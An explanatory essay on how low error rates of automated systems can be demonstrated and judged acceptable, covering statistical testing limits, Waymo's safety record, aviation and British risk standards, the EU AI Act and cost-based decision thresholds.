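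Lean's check establishes only the formal statement it was given. Mathematicians can trust the result without reading the million lines, but someone still has to confirm that the statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intended. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is short and many experts can compare it with the textbooks.

Specifications for ordinary software are much easier to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a checker would correctly certify a program that always returns an empty list. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Nobody has yet written a complete specification for tasks such as driving through roadworks or designing a useful test of an AI system, so there is no exact statement to check.

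## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

When no exact checker exists, people have to estimate a system's error rate by running the system and counting its failures. Lower rates take longer to measure, and the strictest safety targets would take many lifetimes to verify.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

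(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−n·p)

This chance falls to 5% when n·p equals −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If a system has had no failures in n trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the system errs at most 0.1% of the time, because a system with a higher error rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Each failure raises the limit, and the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

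A benchmark of 1,000 questions is therefore too small to tell three nines from four.

| True reliability | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Chance of one error | Chance of more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |

Both systems will often get a perfect score, and a perfect score shows only that reliability is at least 99.7%. With 10,000 questions, the worse system would make about ten errors and the better one about one. A test that counted three or fewer errors as a sign of the better system would identify either system correctly at least 98% of the time. But the answer key would have to be almost flawless. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, the better system would appear to make about eleven errors.

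### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

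The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a good fleet could easily fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet 20% safer would have a 9% chance, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate or to show an improvement, given that some failures will happen.

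| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Precision depends on the number of failures, not directly on the number of miles. To measure a rate to within a fraction δ, with 95% confidence, testers need to see about

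(1.96/δ)²

failures, which is 96 for a margin of 20%. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to collect 96 deaths. Small improvements are also very hard to detect, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

A large improvement is much easier to show. If cars reduced deaths by 80%, a test of 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have about an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers, by an exact calculation. Kalra and Paddock judged it impractical to demonstrate any improvement between 5% and 90%, but they assumed a fleet of 100 cars. When they wrote, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven only 1.3 million miles. Waymo now covers about 50 million miles a quarter and at that pace would pass 580 million around the start of 2028.

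The human death rate used as the benchmark may change during a test that lasts decades. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

### What 270 million Waymo miles show

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, almost as many as RAND's minimum. But that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes.

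In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, empty Waymo car in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. On 14 September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another empty Waymo car that had slowed for a pedestrian while turning right. A different car then hit the rider and drove away (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). Waymo reported to NHTSA that the motorcycle hit the car's rear left corner (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

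The 271 million miles do not include the Dallas crash, because they end in June and cover five other areas. Waymo's percentages for each area imply one crash with a serious or fatal injury in Phoenix (which includes Tempe), two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The 271 million miles therefore probably include two or three fatal crashes, unless police reports that Waymo has not yet obtained reveal others.

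Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the 95% upper confidence limit is 2.3, about twice the national death rate. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeway driving. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

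None of the three crashes seems to have started with a mistake by a Waymo car. If we count only fatal crashes that Waymo's cars caused, the total may be zero, which gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But a fair benchmark would then also have to leave out fatal crashes that other drivers caused. That would make it lower than the national rate, so the result would still be inconclusive.

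Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to show a reduction in more common crashes, where the reductions are far larger than 20%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US research organisation, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment over seven months, enough to estimate the rate of such crashes to within about 22%. These results make a large reduction in deaths likely, but only if software that avoids ordinary crashes also avoids the unusual ones that kill people.

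### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical aircraft equipment has to fail less often than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need 34 years.

In 1993 two papers argued that testing alone can't establish such rates. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies of such systems.

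One way they considered to shorten the test was to chart how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, then extend the curve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% over six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For five other programs, the figure ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

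Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, but a flight-control system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years.

Redundancy would help if separately written programs failed independently. Three programs that each fail on one input in a million would then produce a wrong majority about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also point out that even a very long test can miss rare shared failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal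 no shared failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which updates an initial opinion in the light of evidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure

chance of surviving another s hours = t/(t + s)

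A system that has run for t hours without a failure has only a one in two chance of surviving another t hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, we would need to have already seen a billion such hours.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They also found that some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in testing. For example, the protection system of a nuclear reactor planned for the UK was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the figure for the earlier Sizewell B plant. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics,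 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Why updates weaken old evidence

The rule of three assumes that all n trials tested the same system under the same conditions. Developers break this assumption each time they fix a fault, because their earlier test results apply to the unrepaired system. The repaired system is probably better, but they have no direct evidence of how much better.

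Waymo's miles come from many software versions. If it released a new version every two months, each would cover about 33 million miles before the next one. Even with no deaths, those miles alone could show only that the version's death rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles, eight times the national rate for human drivers. Miles from older versions can't simply be added, because a new release can introduce new faults. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault after Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, none of which could have revealed it.

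Evidence from older versions still has some value, because most updates leave most behaviour largely unchanged. Waymo argues that recent driving makes up a growing share of its total, and that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' versions of safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Combining data across versions is reasonable for estimating the technology's overall effect. The company relies on separate checks before deployment to decide whether a particular release is safe.

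How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after an update depends on what the developers changed. In ordinary software, an engineer may be able to show that an edit affects only one function. Retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so side effects are much harder to rule out. New conditions of use also weaken old evidence, even if the software stays the same. Strigini agreed with the conclusion of RAND's calculation but made this point about it in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

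### Simulation

Simulation addresses both problems because a company can run every new version through billions of virtual miles before releasing it. The company can also replay past failures to check that the new version does not repeat them.

The main weakness of simulated testing is that a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If a hazard causes one crash every ten million miles on real roads but is missing from the simulator, a trillion virtual miles won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but the main doubts are now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right. If the oracle always accepts a certain kind of mistake, running more tests won't expose it.

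In Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. This is good evidence that the software doesn't make the human errors that cause fatal crashes, such as speeding. But a collection of human crashes contains few of the mistakes that only software makes, which are the ones automated driving is most likely to add.

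### Oversampling rare events

Testers can also save time by creating dangerous situations deliberately. The overall failure rate is

sum over situations of (how often it occurs) · (chance of failing in it)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and a self-driving car hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. Ordinary driving would produce one such collision every 100 million miles, so observing ten would take about a billion miles. Staging the encounter 10,000 times on a track or in a simulator would also produce about ten collisions. Multiplying the collision rate in those tests (1 in 1,000) by the frequency of the encounter on the road (1 per 100,000 miles) gives the collision rate per mile on the road.

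The result depends on an accurate estimate of how often the situation occurs. If pedestrians step out three times as often as estimated, the true rate of these collisions is also three times the estimate. A situation that nobody thought to stage adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Oversampling therefore works well for known failure modes but poorly for rare ones that nobody has discovered, because only ordinary driving can put an upper limit on how often those occur.

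### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from its design, from mathematical proofs or from similar products. Suppose they think there is a small probability d that a program contains a serious fault, and otherwise it is perfect. After T hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about

d / (e·T)

This is Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case for a single fault, multiplied by d, the probability that the fault exists. With 10,000 hours of testing and d at 10%, the limit is about four in a million. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the engineers would need d to be about 1 in 37,000, so nearly all the assurance would come from their confidence before the test.

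That confidence is often misplaced. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini says that costly analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". The argument is also much less useful for machine learning than for a short, carefully verified program. Nobody would seriously claim that a neural network trained to drive is probably perfect, so d is close to 1 and the calculation adds little to the test result.

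### Forecasting from the worst cases

Testers can estimate the probability that a language model will give a bad answer without waiting for it to give one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each of a set of test queries would produce a specified harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries, and they used this trend to forecast the risk from up to a thousand times as many queries.

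Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will have a chance of one in 1,000. A company that had seen no harmful answers in testing could still learn from this pattern that it should expect some after launch.

This method gets much more information from a small test than counting failures does, but it depends on the trend continuing. Different curves can fit the same observations and then diverge, as they do in scaling laws. The test queries also have to resemble real ones, and people trying to provoke harmful answers may find kinds of query that the testers never sampled. Developers can check the forecast as use grows, but they can't check it for the rarest failures until users have encountered them.

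## Better than people, or below a fixed limit: two standards for accepting risk

Even when regulators know a system's exact error rate, they need a standard for deciding whether to accept it. They can compare the system with the people who would otherwise do the job, and accept it once it does better. Or they can set a limit on the risk, regardless of how well people do, and require developers to reduce the risk further where practicable.

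### The lives lost by waiting

If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, more people will die if we wait for a better machine before using it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many more in a 2017 report on self-driving cars, *The Enemy of Good*. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind that report. The user chooses how fast travel will grow, how much safer ordinary cars will become, and when self-driving cars will arrive. The user also chooses how quickly self-driving cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, whether they will lead people to travel more, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then estimates each year's road deaths with and without self-driving cars. It does not predict any of the inputs, so its estimates hold only under the user's assumptions.

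The report compares policies that would allow autonomous cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average US driver. In the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives than either of the others under every combination of conditions the researchers explored, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the short term, it did so under nearly all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios.

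| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than people | Almost perfect |
| Safety from 2035 | About 90% better | |
| Year they reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. For each year,

lives saved = deaths expected without the cars × their share of miles × their reduction in the death rate

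Suppose human drivers alone would cause 37,000 deaths a year, about the US figure for 2016, and that self-driving cars' share of miles and their safety both rise linearly. Introducing the cars early then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and introducing them late saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel doesn't grow in this calculation, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

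If the cars released early never got beyond 10% safer than people, they would save about 89,000 lives, far fewer than the cars released later. To match the later cars, they would have to become about 46% safer than people by 2035. The argument for releasing a barely adequate system therefore depends mostly on how fast the system improves afterwards, and it fails if the process of correcting its errors stalls early.

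Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes suggests that improvement on this scale is possible. Waymo achieved it with a few thousand cars, however, whereas RAND argues that widespread use makes the cars improve faster. A company that can learn enough from a small fleet and from simulation has less need to sell millions of mediocre cars first. But if wide use is necessary, the late cars would probably not be almost perfect in 2040, and waiting would do even more harm than the table suggests.

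Kalra accepted that a crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. By RAND's figures, early introduction would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was no more than 47%. This assumes that a backlash would mean the cars never saved anyone, and that introducing them later would carry no risk of a backlash. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse ran a company developing self-driving vehicles and had worked on Google's, and states that neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report.

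A German government commission reached a similar rule by ethical argument. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) holds that the state may license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks". If it does, dangers that technology cannot remove are no reason to refuse a licence. The commission adds that introducing the cars may even be a moral duty, but it thinks forcing people to use them would be questionable.

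Under the German rules, a manufacturer whose cars are safer than human drivers must still monitor the cars it has delivered and improve them where that is possible and reasonable. The commission says its aim is to reduce harm until none is left. A company that achieved the positive balance at launch could therefore break the rules a year later by ignoring a fault it could have fixed.

### Which human?

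The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose 2% of miles are driven by impaired drivers, who crash ten times as often as unimpaired ones. The average crash rate is then 18% above the unimpaired rate, so a car that is 10% safer than average still crashes 6% more often than an unimpaired driver. Switching to that car would make a drunk driver much safer but a careful driver slightly less safe. Robotaxis also replace professional drivers, who are usually sober.

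Britain has put a higher standard into law. Section 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that they must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

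The government's law reform advisers had earlier consulted on three benchmarks: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When a later consultation proposed the careful and competent driver, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Several respondents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one.

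The Department for Transport rejected a higher standard mainly because nobody had defined one that it could measure. It also wanted to match a United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark and is expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. A standard closer to expert driving is possible, though. In its work on automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

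The British standard hasn't taken effect yet. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The full set of regulations should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents.

The draft contains ten principles but no numerical safety target. The department considered requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but British fleets will be too small for some years to show whether they meet such a target. Collision records also arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a new vehicle. So the draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding to instructions from the emergency services.

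The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This inference is more reliable for people than for software. An examiner who sees a learner handle a roundabout well in a 40-minute test can assume the learner will also recognise a flooded road or a row of cones. Waymo's record shows that driving software can be excellent at common situations and poor at a rare one that any new driver would understand, so a behavioural test for software has to include rare situations.

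### The case for a fixed limit

Fixed limits avoid three problems with comparing a system to people. The comparison doesn't help where people don't do the job, it can make a dangerous system seem acceptable if the people it replaces are also dangerous, and it gives developers no reason to make the system safer once it has passed the human level.

Aviation has the best-known limit. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be so unlikely that it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration explains where the number came from. Serious accidents once occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about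 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore began as a comparison with the existing record, and the figure of 100 was a convenient guess. The limit is useful because it gives an engineer responsible for one part of the aircraft a definite target. It comes with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Nobody can measure such low rates for software, so regulators judge it by how rigorously its makers developed and checked it.

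British safety law also requires employers to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The classic interpretation comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does.

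Suppose a company could fit a better sensor to 4,000 cars for £2,000 each, and expects this to prevent two deaths over the cars' lifetime. If it values each death prevented at £2 million, it would spend £8 million for a benefit of £4 million. On an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, it would not fit the sensor. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company must fit it, because £8 million is less than £12 million. At £10,000 a car, the total would be £40 million and the company could refuse. The law doesn't fix the multiple, so companies and regulators can disagree about what it should be.

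*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the three zones that usually go with this rule. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, some are tolerable only after every reasonably practicable reduction, and some are so small that they need little or no regulation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested treating an annual risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public (1 in 1,000 for workers), and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

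### The European Union's "acceptable" residual risk

The EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but doesn't define "acceptable". The text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The company must use design to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible", and must control those it can't eliminate. The Commission's 2021 proposal called for reduction "as far as possible".

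The company makes the first judgement because it runs the risk management process. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The company therefore has some freedom to choose its own limit, but it can't choose one after testing to fit the results.

Teichmann reads the Act as a version of the British rule, with banned uses as intolerable, high-risk systems in the middle zone, and most other AI as broadly acceptable. The fit is imperfect because "technically feasible" sets no limit on cost, so taken literally it could require a precaution that cost far more than its benefit. But the article also allows cost to be considered, since it covers only risks that someone can "reasonably" reduce and calls for an "appropriate balance" among measures. Teichmann also points out that the Act sets no numerical threshold for harms such as discrimination or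 loss of privacy, for which it is hard even to agree on a unit.

These requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Even then, Article 9 won't apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the AI Act leaves most of its requirements for such products to separate EU safety laws.

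### Objections to each standard

Averages can hide who gets hurt. The table gives an invented example for a city that replaces all its human drivers.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 25 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 28 | 30 |
| Road workers | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Deaths fall by 40%, but road workers are two and a half times as likely to die as before, and they gain nothing from the cars while at work. The Ethics Commission compares programming a car to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. It accepts such programming if every road user's risk falls "in equal measure". The road workers in the table could not accept the cars on those grounds.

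Requiring an equal reduction in risk for every group is too strict as a general test, because it would exclude a car that made everyone safer but helped passengers most. The draft British principles are more sensible, since they rule out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Someone who judges the cars by average risk could also reply that refusing them would let 40 more people die each year. That reply is strong if the choice is all or nothing, but much weaker if the operator could protect the road workers by keeping its cars away from roadworks.

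Unfamiliar failures also trouble people more than familiar ones. Many people found it especially disturbing that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, though human drivers injure far more people every day. There is some reason for this reaction. A drunk driver's crash teaches us little new about drunk drivers, but a car that does something no person would do reveals a kind of rare failure that nobody had counted, and every car with the same software may share it. The reaction may also be partly prejudice against machines, which may fade. The Ethics Commission recalls that people feared electronically controlled lifts when they were new, and lifts are now among the safest forms of transport.

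Repeating a mistake after a warning looks like negligence even if average performance remains good. In its discussion of airbags, the commission says that a death caused by an airbag inflating wrongly is still a wrong, but that the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect. A warning changes what one can reasonably expect. When the first car entered a closed lane, its engineers may have had no reason to foresee the situation, but after that they had every reason to expect it to happen again.

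It would still be unfair to judge a fleet as if it were one driver with a long list of offences. Waymo's cars drive nearly four million miles a week, about as much as 300 ordinary drivers cover in a year. They entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in about six weeks, or about once for every 160 years of an ordinary person's driving, although most of those miles were on city streets, where the cars could not have met a closed freeway lane. A court would hardly regard 11 people who each made one such mistake as reckless. It is fairer to judge the company by whether it took every reasonable step once it knew of the problem, including keeping the cars off freeways until it had a repair that worked.

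Strict limits can lead to more deaths by delaying safer technology, as applying British risk figures to American roads shows. The 37,000 US road deaths in 2016 amounted to about one for every 8,700 people, which is above the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers did all the driving, the risk would fall to about 1 in 9,700. A regulator who applied the limit rigidly would still reject the cars and leave people with more dangerous human drivers. To bring the risk below the stricter British figure of one in a million, the cars would have to be about 115 times as safe as human drivers.

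The harm a delay does depends on how dangerous the present arrangement is. When regulators hold up a new airliner, passengers fly in older ones that are already very safe, so an extremely strict limit does little harm. Delaying self-driving cars does more harm because people keep driving themselves, which is much more dangerous than flying. The harm also depends on how much the limit blocks. RAND's estimate of half a million lives lost is for keeping self-driving cars off every road in the country for an extra 20 years, and closing one type of road to one company for a few months would lead to far fewer deaths.

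### How safe people want machines to be

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from what people already tolerated. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its economic benefit. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. Acceptable risk also appeared to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

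This method assumes that people knew the risks and had a real choice. Someone who lives near a power station may put up with it only because moving is expensive. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly how much risk they would accept in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in the United States, rated 30 activities and technologies and generally thought that current risks were too high. Their answers depended partly on whether a risk was new, poorly understood or dreaded. The group was small and unusual, but the study is good evidence that people can tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable.

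In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people about whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. They asked some about self-driving cars and others about human drivers. People tolerated self-driving cars as much as human drivers only when the cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the participants wanted the risk to be about one hundredth of the present risk from traffic.

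Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark on that measure, which would just pass the first of these tests. The 95% reduction in serious injuries makes them about 20 times as safe, far short of 100. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that if the cars are to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

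British evidence suggests that how safe people want automated vehicles to be depends on how the question is put. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports on six government-commissioned workshops, held in three places, where people had time to discuss the benchmark of a "careful and competent driver". Support for it was moderate, and grew once participants understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets. They found the phrase vague, and tended to describe good driving by behaviour rather than by statistics.

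A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support, even though many respondents did not name safety as a priority. It also found that telling people about the cars' safety features worked better than telling them about human error, which is awkward for companies that rely mainly on comparing their cars with human drivers.

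None of these studies measures whether people accept a ride in a driverless car when one is available. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and its passengers, who chose to take the risk, presumably find it acceptable. On Starr's evidence, a road worker who is exposed to the same cars without having chosen to be would be entitled to expect far more safety than a passenger.

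### California's freeway ban

California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is a test case for both standards. Waymo's average record excludes freeways, so it doesn't show that the company's cars do better than people there. A regulator who looked only at that average would not have imposed the ban. To apply the better-than-people standard properly, the regulator would need to compare how often human drivers and Waymo's cars enter closed lanes, per closure they encounter.

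Even without those rates, one can estimate how often entries into closed lanes would have to be fatal for the ban to save lives. Suppose Waymo would have driven a million freeway miles a week, and the ban lasts 13 weeks. Human drivers covering those miles instead would cause about 0.14 deaths at the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. (Freeways are safer per mile than other roads, so this is probably too high.) At the autumn's rate, Waymo's cars would have entered closed lanes about 20 more times. If the cars would have caused no other deaths, the ban saves lives if more than about one in 140 of those entries would have killed someone.

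Nobody was hurt in the autumn's 11 entries, but that is too few to rule out a chance of death as high as 24% per entry. So even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths can easily defend the ban. That might not be true if the ban lasted for years or covered the city streets where the evidence for Waymo is strong.

The Department of Motor Vehicles found an imminent hazard without using a comparison or a numerical limit. That finding works much like the intolerable zone in the British scheme, since a good record elsewhere can't make up for it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department excluded freeways from Waymo's permit but did not withdraw it. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo may return to freeways once it proves that its cars can safely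 handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

The rule of reasonable practicability would probably have led to the same result. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the hazard completely, while Waymo loses some rides and its passengers lose some convenience. Those losses would be hard to call grossly disproportionate to the danger to people working on foot beside moving traffic. Under the draft British principles, the cars would also have had trouble meeting the requirements on roadworks and emergency services, even though they hadn't hit anyone.

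The charge of negligence depends partly on when the last three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. Sataua reports that they entered on 5 November, the day before Waymo released its update, but according to the recall report they entered three days after the update. If the earlier date is right, these entries don't show that the November update failed, but they still happened more than four months after Waymo had finished installing the June repair.

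## How costs set the acceptable error in medicine, face recognition and language models

Fixed limits and comparisons with people both measure a system by the total harm it does. But most systems can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of another, and one kind may do much more harm than the other. A third standard is to assign a cost to each kind of error and accept the errors that remain when the expected cost is lowest.

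### False alarms and misses

Suppose a system estimates the probability, p, that a patient has a disease, and then either raises an alarm or clears the patient. A false alarm (a false positive) costs c_FP, and a miss (a false negative) costs c_FN. An alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·c_FP. Clearing the patient is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p·c_FN. The alarm is cheaper when p is above

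p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p* is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 5%, and the system should raise alarms about many people who are probably healthy.

The policy with the lowest total cost can make far more mistakes than the most accurate one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a 2% risk of a disease and the other 100 have a 10% risk, and that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19.

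| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | 0 | 28 | 2.8% | 532 |
| Raise an alarm for the 10% group | 90 | 18 | 10.8% | 432 |
| Raise an alarm for everyone | 972 | 0 | 97.2% | 972 |

Raising an alarm for the higher-risk group nearly quadruples the error rate but cuts the cost by 19%. An error rate alone therefore can't show whether a system is good enough.

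### When to decline to answer

Many systems can also abstain, for example by passing a case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out when they should do so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let p now be the system's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_error, while abstaining costs c_abstain whatever the right answer is. The system should answer only when

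p > 1 − c_abstain/c_error

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 20 for an error, the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 95%. If the two penalties are equal, that threshold falls to zero and the system should always answer.

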